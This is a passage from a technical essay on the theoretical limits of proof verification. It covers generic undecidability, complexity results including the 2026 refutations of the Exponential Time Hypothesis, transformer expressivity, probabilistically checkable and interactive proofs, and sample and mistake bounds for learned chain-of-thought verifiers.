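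*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves a similar result, first published in 2006, for Turing machines whose tape has a left end and extends infinitely to the right. For each of a program's n states and each of the two symbols the head can read, an instruction gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, so there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ such programs. As long as a randomly chosen program keeps entering new states, its moves are independent and equally likely to be left or right, because nothing so far has restricted the instructions for the new state. For any fixed k, the program is unlikely to return to an earlier state within its first k steps if n is large. A theorem of Pólya implies that a random walk from the left end of the tape eventually steps off it with probability one. Almost every program therefore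 runs off the tape before it repeats a state or halts, and simulating n steps is enough to detect this.

Hamkins and Miasnikov count running off the tape as not halting, so almost no programs halt under their definition. If they counted it as halting, almost all would. The halting problem is easy on almost all programs under both conventions, but the proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions. In 2016, Bienvenu and colleagues described that case as open. For every version of the machine, about 13.5% of programs (1/e²) contain no instruction that leads to the halting state, so a checker can immediately determine that they never halt.

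Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, prove that the halting problem is undecidable on every strongly generic set, meaning a set whose excluded share of inputs shrinks exponentially fast. On some machines, a program that is never wrong can answer all but a vanishing share of halting questions, but the unanswered share cannot shrink exponentially fast.

Köhler and colleagues examine how results about halting depend on what counts as a program. They use BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, two of which are brackets that must match. Among all strings of n symbols, the share with matching brackets falls at least as fast as 1/√n. If strings with unmatched brackets count as programs that never halt, "does not halt" is the right answer for almost every long string.

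The result reverses if only correctly written programs count. Any BF program of m symbols can be given an opening loop that the machine skips, with anything inside it. These variants all behave like the original and make up at least 8⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ of all longer programs, so every behaviour keeps at least a fixed share of the programs, however long they get. An earlier theorem of Jakoby and Schindelhauer then implies that any procedure that always answers is wrong on at least a fixed positive share of inputs at every sufficiently large length, though that share may be smaller for a better procedure.

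Astor shows that renumbering the inputs can make almost any problem look easy. If a program answers correctly on infinitely many inputs, some renumbering makes those inputs almost all of the total. The new numbering is usually very artificial. Astor suggests calling a problem easy on almost all inputs only if this stays true under every renumbering that a program can carry out, and proves that the halting problem fails this test.

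### Error rates without padding

Bienvenu and colleagues restrict the programming language instead. Their programs are strings of bits, and the language must be optimal, meaning that, compared with any other language, its shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer. A language full of useless strings can fail this condition. The failure rate of a procedure at length n is the share of programs of up to n bits for which it gives a wrong answer or no answer.

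| Procedures considered | Result |
|---|---|
| all | each procedure's failure rate stays above some positive number at all sufficiently large lengths |
| all | a single positive number, the same for every procedure, bounds the failure rate from below at infinitely many lengths |
| all | for every ε > 0, some procedure has a failure rate below ε at infinitely many lengths |
| never wrong | whether the failure rate can fall below every ε at infinitely many lengths depends on the optimal language |

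The proof of the lower bound for each procedure uses the number of halting programs of up to n bits, which nobody can describe in much fewer than n bits. Suppose a procedure fails on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ programs of up to n bits. One can run it on all of them until at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ lack an answer, then count its "halts" answers. This count differs from the true number by at most a small multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, so the correction takes only about n − d bits to write down. The correction, d and the procedure's text together describe the true number. If d kept growing, this description would eventually be too short, so d has an upper bound and the failure rate, roughly 2⁻ᵈ, has a positive lower bound.

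The bound is very weak for a large program because the description includes the program's text. A contradiction arises only when the saving d exceeds roughly the length of that text. For a network with a trillion one-byte weights, the proof therefore allows a failure rate as low as about 2 to the power of minus eight trillion.

A lower bound that is the same for all procedures requires special lengths. Bienvenu and colleagues choose a length n whose binary digits begin with the procedure's text. Anyone who knows n can then read off the procedure, so its text adds almost nothing to the description, and d cannot exceed a constant that is the same for every procedure. For the trillion-weight network, such an n has at least eight trillion binary digits, so programs of length n are too long for any physical computer to store.

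A simple procedure achieves the low failure rates at infinitely many lengths. The share of programs that halt never settles as the length n grows, but there is a highest level to which it keeps returning. The procedure uses a fraction r just below that level. It runs all programs to find lengths at which the share that halts exceeds r. At such a length, it waits until a share r has halted, then outputs "halts" for those programs and "does not halt" for the rest. At large lengths the true share is at most slightly above r, so the procedure misses few halting programs, and all its errors are false rejections. Each suitable r is an ordinary fraction, but no program can produce one for every ε, because it would then compute the highest level, which Bienvenu and colleagues prove is random in the technical sense.

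For procedures that are never wrong, the answer depends on the optimal language. In some optimal languages, the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order. If a procedure is given the approximate share of programs of one length that halt, it can accept the beginning of the list, reject the end, and abstain on a narrow band in between. Bienvenu and colleagues extend this to several consecutive lengths, which together contain nearly all programs up to the longest length.

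The trick fails in effectively optimal languages. Programs in any other language can be translated into such a language by a translator that always halts, adds at most a constant number of bits and preserves what each program does, including whether it halts. Bienvenu and colleagues follow Lynch's argument for this case, which counts a string as compressible if some program less than half its length can print it. Compressible strings are rare, so a procedure that is never wrong can rarely answer "compressible". It can answer "incompressible" only finitely often, because otherwise a short program could search for a very long string with that label and print it, which would make the string compressible. The procedure therefore gives no answer for almost all strings.

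A program can list the compressible strings, so whether a string is compressible can be posed as a halting question in some programming language. The translator converts each string into a program in the effectively optimal language, where the translated strings make up a fixed share of all programs. At every length beyond some point, any procedure that is never wrong leaves at least a fixed share of programs undecided. In effectively optimal languages, a procedure that may be wrong can do much better at infinitely many lengths.

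The same two lower bounds apply to randomised procedures. Their failure rate is the probability, over a random program and random coin tosses, of a wrong answer or no answer. The proof is similar, except that it adds up the probabilities of the answer "halts" instead of counting such answers. Coin tosses do not help a procedure that is never wrong, because a deterministic program can search through all their outcomes and use the first answer it finds.

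The apparent contradiction between these bounds and *Most programs stop quickly or never halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008) comes from the paper's assumption that running times follow a computable probability distribution. Under that assumption, Calude and Stay compute, for any program length N and any k, a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. If this bound applied to the actual running times of randomly chosen programs in an optimal language, one could stop each program still running at T, answer "does not halt", and keep the failure rate below 2⁻ᵏ at every length. For large k, that would contradict the lower bound shared by all procedures.

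Calude and Stay defend the postulate by showing that the times at which an N-bit program can halt are very sparse beyond roughly 2ᴺ. But a sparse set of times can still include the halting times of a substantial share of programs. Bienvenu and colleagues use the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, to describe how long one must wait for all but a given fraction of the halting programs to halt.

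### From programs to sentences

These error rates are for halting and do not transfer directly to first-order validity, because translating a program into a sentence multiplies its length. For example, if programs of n bits become sentences of 10n symbols, there are at most 2ⁿ such sentences, an exponentially small share of all sentences of that length. A verifier could be wrong about every one of them and still have an error rate close to zero. The lower bounds would apply to validity only if the translation added no more than a constant number of symbols.

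Padding gives a weaker result for validity itself. Let S be any first-order sentence, T a fixed valid sentence and X an arbitrary one. The sentence "S and (T or X)" is valid exactly when S is. As X varies, these variants of S make up a fixed positive share of all long sentences, provided that allowing one more symbol multiplies the number of sentences by at most a constant. Under this proviso, a program that is never wrong and classifies almost all sentences must classify at least one variant of S, so running it on all the variants in parallel would decide whether S is valid. No such program can exist, because first-order validity is undecidable. Myasnikov and Rybalov's generic amplification is a method of constructing problems that remain undecidable on every set containing almost all inputs.

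Several results by Rybalov concern logical theories rather than halting. *Generic complexity of first-order theories* (Rybalov, 2011) reviews work with Myasnikov on undecidable first-order theories in general, including the theory without axioms, which consists of the valid first-order sentences. A universal theory contains only sentences of the form "for all x, y, …" followed by a quantifier-free condition. *Generic undecidability of universal theories* (Rybalov, 2019) proves that every undecidable universal theory remains undecidable for almost all inputs. By a theorem of Matiyasevich, no algorithm can decide every statement that certain whole numbers exist, such as solutions to a polynomial equation. *Generic undecidability of existential theory of integer numbers ring* (Rybalov, 2016) shows that these statements remain undecidable on any decidable set containing almost all of them.

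Provability in arithmetic behaves similarly. If formal arithmetic is consistent, some statements are undecidable, meaning it neither proves nor refutes them, and these cannot all be discarded as rare exceptions. Rybalov (2015), in *Generic incompleteness of formal arithmetic*, proved this for discarded sets whose share shrinks exponentially, and Rybalov (2017), in *Generic Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, proved it for all negligible sets. If G is undecidable, so is every padded statement "G and (T or X)" with T provable, because it is equivalent to G. These padded statements are too common to fit into a negligible set. A verifier that accepts only provable statements and rejects only refutable ones therefore leaves more than a negligible share of arithmetic statements unanswered.

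None of this prevents a learned verifier from being right on almost all first-order sentences. Given "S and (T or X)", a verifier could search for a derivation of S for as many steps as X has symbols, and output "not valid" if it found none. For each S, its answers are correct once X is long enough. A verifier that always gave the same answer would be wrong on at least a fixed positive share of sentences if sentences grow no faster than the proviso allows, because "T or X" is always valid and "not T, and X" never is. Padding and the results about halting do not settle whether some program is right on almost all first-order sentences in ordinary notation.

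### The statements people ask about

The main objection to using these theorems as a guide to practice is that people do not ask about uniformly random strings. They have little reason to ask whether "S and (T or X)" is valid when X is a random string a thousand symbols long. Meyer had already dropped the condition that the sentences be interesting, and whether a procedure can be right on most sentences can depend entirely on that condition.

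The questions people care about can all lie in a negligible set of inputs. Suppose we encode question number n as a string of n zeros and define the answer for any string containing a 1 as "no". A program that answers "no" whenever it sees a 1, and otherwise gives no answer, is never wrong and covers almost all strings, but it answers none of the original questions. Jockusch and Schupp use this encoding to show that any problem, however hard, has a version that is easy on almost all inputs.

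Real questions can also be easier than the worst case. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for scheduling and transport problems, takes exponential time on examples that Klee and Minty constructed. But Jockusch and Schupp point out that such examples do not come up in practice, and that the algorithm runs hundreds of times a day, almost always very quickly.

Suppose instead that statements come from a fixed source, each with some probability. The probabilities add up to one, so for any ε > 0 some finite list of statements has total probability at least 1 − ε. A program that stores the correct verdicts for that list and guesses on everything else has an error rate of at most ε. Undecidability therefore sets no positive lower limit on the error rate for any fixed source, although the correct verdicts for the list may be very hard to find. The lower limits in the density theorems come from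 weighting all statements up to a given length equally and then letting that length grow.

They therefore do not determine a verifier's error rate in use, which depends on where its statements come from. A verifier may be given mostly textbook exercises, which have short derivations, or mostly conjectures that mathematicians selected because known methods had failed on them. Its error rate on the exercises gives little indication of its error rate on the conjectures.

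## Computing time and random checks with guaranteed error

Algorithms can decide whether a propositional formula is valid and whether a derivation of at most k symbols exists, but they can take impractically long. The truth table of a propositional formula with 100 basic statements has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and a computer that checks a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

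### Validity and short proofs

The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. Complexity theorists count these questions as tractable. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of truth values makes a propositional formula true. The certificate is that choice of values. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. Propositional validity is in coNP because a single row of a formula's truth table can show that the formula is not valid.

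Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every question in NP translates into it in polynomial time. The translated formula describes a run of the certificate checker, with variables for the content of each memory cell at each step, and is satisfiable exactly when the checker accepts some certificate. This result implies that validity is coNP-complete. For any question in coNP, the opposite question is in NP, so it translates into a formula F that is satisfiable exactly when the original answer is "no". The formula "not F" is then valid exactly when the original answer is "yes".

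A derivation can serve as a certificate of validity, but it may be exponentially long. If some exact checker accepted a polynomial-length derivation for every valid propositional formula, validity would be in NP and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

First-order theorems have no computable bound on the length of their proofs, so the user has to choose a bound k. Deciding whether a derivation of at most k symbols exists is in NP if the time allowed grows polynomially with k. The derivation is the certificate, and an exact checker tests it.

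This question is also NP-complete. Take the premises "a is red" and "b is not red" and any propositional formula F. Replace the basic statements in F with "x₁ is red", "x₂ is red" and so on, and put ∃x₁ ∃x₂ … in front. If F is satisfiable, the resulting sentence has a fairly short derivation from the premises, which uses a for each statement that should be true and b for each that should be false, works out the truth of F piece by piece, and then introduces the quantifiers. If F is not satisfiable, the sentence is false in every situation, so it cannot be derived from the two premises at any length. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

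The technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), recounts a 1956 letter from Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could entirely take over mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions.

These classifications describe the hardest inputs of each length. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools often solve practical instances of satisfiability and calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches.

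### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, the formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins at most three basic statements or their negations with "or". Tseitin's encoding converts other formulas to this form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its proofs. The encoding introduces a new variable for the result of each connective. For example, if z stands for "x or y", three short clauses force z to have the same truth value as "x or y". The formula grows by at most a constant factor.

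In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some number c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm runs in time roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and a Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered and which also has a Lean proof.

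The refutation works because log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰, before multiplying by the constant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm tries all assignments whenever the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of Anthropic's type can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so neither algorithm, as it stands, will speed up any verifier.

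The new algorithms also leave P versus NP open, since a running time can be far below 2ᶜⁿ and still far above any polynomial. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt formulated in 1990. It rules out a running time of 2 to the power of Lᵃ for formulas of length L and any fixed a below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that many hardness results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

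The refutation does not automatically speed up the search for short proofs either. Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It also reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that if a multitape Turing machine can check a certificate in T steps, a program can search for one in 2 to the power of about T(log log T)³/√(log T) steps. Trying every string of k symbols takes 2 to the power of a constant times k steps. The new method is therefore faster, for very large k, if checking a derivation takes a number of steps proportional to k. If checking takes k · log k steps, the extra logarithm cancels the gain.

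In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P differs from NP at 97% before the refutation and 95% after it. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A reward model that outputs a score immediately has much less computing time than these algorithms. Almost all large language models are transformers, which send their input through a fixed number of layers and process all positions within a layer in parallel. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but does not increase the number of consecutive stages.

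*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by Merrill and Sabharwal, turns this observation into a theorem about circuits. A threshold circuit consists of gates for "and", "or", "not" and "more than half of the inputs are 1". The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that stays constant as the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that TC⁰ circuits can simulate a transformer with any weights if it stores each internal value with a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. *LED* (2026) notes that if the number of bits stays constant, the transformer falls into the smaller class AC⁰, which has no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

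Deciding logical consequence can lie outside TC⁰ even when the logic is simple. Suppose the premises are facts such as p and rules such as "if p and q, then r". A program can find what follows by adding the conclusion of any rule whose conditions it already has, until nothing new appears. This takes polynomial time, but each addition may depend on the previous one. The problem is P-complete, so if TC⁰ is smaller than P, as complexity theorists conjecture, no transformer solves it in one pass for inputs of every length.

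Checking a fully explicit derivation is much better suited to one pass. If each line cites its rule, the lines it uses and the assumptions it depends on, a circuit can check all lines at once. In the derivation with L(x, y), it can look for the symbol a in the assumption behind line 4 while it compares line 2 with line 1. Comparing strings and matching brackets are both in TC⁰. Checking in one pass becomes difficult again when the author leaves gaps or when a single step hides a long calculation, as it can in Lean.

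The theorem sets only an upper limit on what a transformer can compute. A transformer might be unable to do everything such a circuit can, and training might fail to find the right weights. Like undecidability, the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a network with enough layers might still handle every rule problem that fits into a fixed input window.

### What written steps add

A generative verifier can write intermediate results into its analysis and reread them, so each new word adds another pass through the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that t written steps are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, under slightly idealised assumptions about how the transformer attends to earlier text and rescales its internal numbers. A single pass cannot handle the examples in the table if the usual conjectures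 about TC⁰ hold.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Limit on what the transformer can decide | Example that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | TC⁰, as with no written steps | none |
| proportional to n | problems that need memory proportional to n at most | working out a propositional formula for given truth values |
| proportional to n² | problems that need memory proportional to n² at most | following chains of rules with one condition each, "if p, then q" |
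| any fixed power of n | exactly P | rules with several conditions, "if p and q, then r" |

The first row comes from *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026). With a fixed alphabet, there are only polynomially many texts of length c · log n, so a circuit can test them all in parallel and accept if one is the transformer's own accepting text. This adds only two layers of gates. A comment this short before the verdict therefore adds no power of this kind. The same paper shows that an outside program with its own memory can do the sequential work instead. The program follows connections through a network of N points and queries the model only about whether one point links directly to another, at most N² times.

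An outcome reward model that reads a solution with large gaps must fill them within a fixed number of layers. A process reward model makes one pass per step, but if the user only takes the lowest score, these passes do not build on one another and could all run in parallel. Its advantage is that the solution already contains the intermediate results. A generative verifier that can write enough tokens can carry out any polynomial-time check, including those an exact checker performs.

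A quadratic number of steps can be impractical, since it means 100 million tokens of analysis for a derivation of 10,000 tokens. Deciding whether a short proof exists is also NP-complete, so by the equivalence with P, analyses of polynomial length could fill every gap that has a short proof only if P = NP.

### Reading a proof at random places

Probabilistically checkable proofs let a verifier read only a few randomly chosen places in a specially encoded proof and still catch a false claim with a known probability. A theorem guarantees this probability for every input, whereas a learned verifier's error rate is measured on a sample of proofs.

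If one line in 1,000 of an ordinary derivation is wrong, a verifier that reads 20 random lines finds it only 2% of the time. For random checks to work, the encoding has to spread every error over the whole text. One way is to replace a string of bits with a table that records, for every subset of positions, whether the number of ones there is odd or even. If two strings differ anywhere, their tables differ in exactly half of the entries. This is because, for any position where the strings differ, each subset without that position can be paired with the same subset plus that position, and the tables differ for exactly one subset in each pair. Comparing one random entry therefore reveals the difference half the time.

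The rules of logic can be tested in a similar way:

1. The prover, who wants to convince the verifier, translates the work of an exact checker into equations between bits, such as z = xy for "z is the result of x and y". A correct derivation satisfies all of them.
2. The prover supplies one table of odd-or-even entries for the bits and another for all products of two bits.
3. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, and adds up the included equations, counting only odd and even. If any equation fails, the sum fails with probability one half.
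4. The verifier evaluates the sum by reading one entry from each table. A few more random entries test whether the tables are close to genuine ones.

The tables in this version are exponentially long. The PCP theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved in the 1990s, gives polynomial-length proof encodings for every problem in NP, and the verifier still reads only a constant number of bits. A later version by Dinur keeps the encoded proof nearly as short as the unencoded one.

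Suppose the claim is that a derivation of at most k symbols exists, and each run of the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most one half. The chance that 20 independent runs all accept a false claim is then at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. This bound holds for every false claim and every text a prover could write, as long as the prover fixes the text before the verifier chooses where to read. If the claim is true, a text with a single misprint may still pass, but this is harmless because a derivation does exist.

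### Asking a learned verifier twenty times

A developer can also sample a generative verifier 20 times on the same proof and accept the proof only if all 20 verdicts are positive. If the verifier accepts this proof with probability p in each sample, all 20 verdicts are positive with probability p²⁰. For a wrong proof with p equal to one half, this is again about one in a million. If p is 1, the wrong proof passes however many samples the developer takes.

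A verifier's average error rate does not show whether repeated sampling will reduce its errors. Suppose two verifiers each accept 5% of wrong proofs when sampled once, and a proof must pass 20 independent samples to be accepted. The first verifier has a 5% chance of accepting any wrong proof on each sample, so its false acceptance rate falls to about one in 10²⁶. The second accepts a fixed 4% of wrong proofs every time and has about a 1% chance of accepting each of the others, so its rate stays at about 4%. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the checker's random coin tosses limit the chance of accepting any false claim, so repeated checks reduce the error as they do for the first verifier. No theorem guarantees this for a learned verifier.

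Requiring unanimity also means rejecting more correct proofs. If the verifier accepts a correct proof 95% of the time, the proof has a 36% chance of passing all 20 samples. A majority vote avoids most of these rejections but can make false acceptances more common. A wrong proof that the verifier accepts 60% of the time wins a majority of 21 votes about 83% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of p, but p measures how the network responds to the proof, not whether the proof is correct.

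Majority votes work when the theory guarantees whether each round's failure probability is above or below one half. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), an honest prover fails each round with probability at most δ, which is below one third. The verifier runs more than 36 · log(2/δ) rounds and rejects if more than half of them fail, which keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting the honest prover's proof below δ. For δ = 0.001, this takes about 270 rounds with natural logarithms.

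Using several differently trained verifiers may reduce the errors they share, but the guarantee would need a bound on how often they all accept the same wrong proof. Choosing the best-scoring proof from many candidates makes shared errors more dangerous because it favours proofs that the verifier reliably accepts.

The guarantee requires someone to first produce a complete formal proof and then encode it. A learned verifier can read a proof in ordinary English, for which no known encoding spreads a faulty inference over the whole text. A user who already has a formal proof can usually run an exact checker on all of it, with no probability of error. Random checks are mainly useful when the verifier has far less computing time than the prover.

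### Trained provers and fixed verifiers

In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask the prover questions, which lets it guarantee a bound on its error even for claims that may have no short proof. One such claim is that a propositional formula is valid, meaning that its negation has no satisfying assignments. A protocol based on Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan (1992) tests this claim. It turns the negation into a polynomial that is 1 for satisfying assignments and 0 for all others, replacing "x and y" with xy and "not x" with 1 − x. All calculations are done modulo a prime q larger than 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. The prover claims that the polynomial's values over all 2ⁿ assignments add up to 0.

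The prover first sums the original polynomial over every variable except x₁ and sends the result, a polynomial g in x₁. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0, picks a random number r, and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, this time leaving x₂ open. After n rounds every variable has a random value, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at those values without the prover's help. If the first claim is false, the prover must send a wrong polynomial in place of g to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so the chance that a false claim leads to a true one in any round is at most d/q. For 100 variables and 400 clauses of three statements each, the total chance of deceiving the verifier is below one in 10²⁵. The verifier runs in polynomial time, but the prover may need exponential time.

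Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) use this division of labour in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, where they train a model as the prover and keep the verifier as a fixed algorithm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the resulting guarantees. The bound on false acceptances holds for every possible prover and for each input separately. The rate at which the model convinces the verifier of correct answers is only an average over a distribution of inputs. A badly trained model therefore causes more rejections, but false acceptances stay within the bound.

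A verifier can check a greatest common divisor without any information about how a model found it. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 42 and 30, along with the equation 3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 42 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, so none can be larger than 6.

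This approach requires a handwritten verifier that has been proved sound, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out, and nobody has one for informal mathematical prose. The paper trains both the prover and the verifier. Researchers have also studied when an equilibrium of a prover-verifier game, in which neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone, corresponds to a valid proof system. If training stops before reaching such an equilibrium, the verifier's error has no guaranteed bound.

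## What learning theory says about training a verifier

Learning theory offers guarantees for trained verifiers, but the guarantees depend on assumptions about the training data. In a 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues derive guarantees for verifiers that check a derivation one step at a time and stop at the first one they reject. Training selects one verifier from a fixed class of candidates. For example, a verifier with 20 on/off settings gives a class of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates. Most of the results assume that one candidate is perfect, although the developer does not know which.

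### Accuracy on familiar derivations

The least demanding goal is a low error rate on derivations from a fixed source, such as one language model's solutions to random exercises. The training data are random derivations from that source, each labeled with its first faulty step or as correct. The verifier makes an error if it accepts a faulty derivation, rejects a correct one, or reports the wrong step as the first fault.

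The learner picks any candidate verifier that agrees with all the labels. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with N candidates, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε labeled derivations are enough to get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with the labels on m random derivations with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most N such candidates, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the labels is at most N · e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

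With 2²⁰ candidates, an error rate of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95, ln N is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so about 1,700 derivations are enough. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 derivations. A developer choosing among 1,000 prompts for a language model needs about 990 labelled derivations, if one of the prompts works perfectly.

The formula is much less useful for training a whole network. A trillion one-byte weights allow 2 to the power of eight trillion candidates, for which the formula gives about 550 trillion derivations. This is an upper limit, and a network may need far fewer. Another version of the bound replaces ln N with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. This version also covers some infinite classes of candidates, and the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the derivations' maximum length.

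These guarantees apply only to derivations from the original source, and the verifier's feedback can change the source. If the verifier rejects the fourth step of a language model's derivation, the model may rewrite that step and try again. The new derivation is no longer a random draw from the original source, so the verifier's error rate on it could be much higher.

Retrying is a problem even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose a model can produce only wrong solutions to some problem, and the verifier accepts each one with probability 1%, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 63%.

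### Rejecting every faulty derivation

A stricter goal is for the verifier to reject every faulty derivation on most problems, however many attempts the generator makes. The problems must come from a fixed source, but the derivations may come from any generator. The amount of data needed to train such a verifier depends on how many correct derivations the learner sees.

Suppose first that each training problem comes with all its correct derivations, and that there are only a few. The learner arranges them in a tree that branches wherever two derivations diverge. At each point in the tree, it creates a negative example from every possible next step that is not in the tree. If a candidate verifier accepts a faulty derivation of the problem, it must accept the step at which that derivation leaves the tree, which is one of the negative examples. A candidate that agrees with all the examples is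 therefore right about every derivation of the training problems. The earlier calculation then applies with problems in place of derivations, so about 1,700 problems are enough.

This method requires a finite list of possible steps. Limiting the length of the text makes the list finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible steps of length ten, too many for any computer to check a candidate against. A developer can test the candidate on a sample, but it may then accept a wrong step outside the sample.

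There can also be too many correct derivations to list. Ten proof steps that do not depend on one another can be written in 3,628,800 orders. If the list contains only one of these orders, a verifier that meets the goal rejects all the others.

A verifier this strict can also solve problems. If a problem has only one correct derivation, one can find it by trying every possible first step until the verifier outputs YES, then every possible second step, and so on. This works because the verifier must reject even valid steps that don't lead to the solution. If the verifier only has to reject faulty complete derivations, checking is again easier than solving. Balcan and colleagues give the example of propositional formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment. A program can check a proposed assignment quickly, but under a standard conjecture no efficient algorithm can find the satisfying one.

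Now suppose the learner sees only one random correct derivation per problem and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues build a verifier that accepts a derivation only if every candidate that accepts all the training examples also accepts it. The perfect candidate is always among these, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty derivation. However, it may reject many correct ones.

Limiting these false rejections takes much more data. The learner must rule out every group of candidates that together reject too many correct derivations. There are up to 2ᴺ groups, so the ln N in the formula becomes N · ln 2. If the verifier may reject more than a fraction η of the correct derivations on at most a fraction ε of problems, the bound is (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε). The table compares the three settings for 2²⁰ candidates at 95% confidence.

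| Goal | Training data | Amount that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| errors on at most 1% of derivations from one source | random derivations with the first fault marked | about 1,700 derivations |
| no errors of either kind on 99% of problems | random problems, each with all its correct derivations | about 1,700 problems |
| no false acceptances, and on 99% of problems at most 10% of correct derivations rejected | random problems, each with one random correct derivation | about 727 million derivations |

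For some classes, no learning method can avoid the dependence on N. Balcan and colleagues construct such a class by dividing all possible derivations of one problem into N groups and having each candidate verifier reject exactly one group. A correct derivation shows only that its own group is acceptable. After N/4 examples, or 262,144 in this case, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct derivations has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty one.

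Other classes of the same size are much easier to learn. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and each of the 2²⁰ candidates permits a different subset of them. The learner can collect the axioms that appear in correct derivations and reject any derivation that uses another one. Combining candidates in this class always gives another member of the class, so the proof has to cover only N verifiers instead of 2ᴺ groups. About 17,000 derivations are then enough to meet the same goal. The number of candidates therefore matters less than whether the learner can tell from correct derivations which rules are allowed.

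### Counting mistakes in a changing stream

*Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues (titled *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers* in its conference version), also drops the assumption that problems come from a fixed source. The learner receives derivations one at a time, in any order, possibly from an opponent who has seen all its previous verdicts. It either names the first faulty step or accepts the whole derivation, and then an expert gives the correct verdict. Naming too late a step counts as a false acceptance, and naming too early a step counts as a false rejection. The theory bounds the total number of mistakes, no matter how many derivations arrive.

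If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, and the perfect candidate always remains. A learner with 2²⁰ candidates therefore makes at most 20 mistakes.

A learner that must never make a false acceptance can accept a derivation only if all the remaining candidate verifiers accept it. Each false rejection may eliminate just one of the N candidates, so the limit is N − 1 mistakes. The learner can reach this limit when each candidate rejects a different derivation and accepts all others, because it must then reject every derivation it has not yet seen labelled as correct. If the learner may make one false acceptance, it can accept every derivation until its first mistake, which identifies the one faulty derivation, and it makes no more mistakes.

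The table shows how the largest possible total of both kinds of mistake falls as the learner is allowed more false acceptances. The second column comes from a general formula in the paper.

| False acceptances allowed | Upper limit for any class of 2²⁰ candidates | Each candidate rejects one derivation | Each candidate permits a subset of 20 axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
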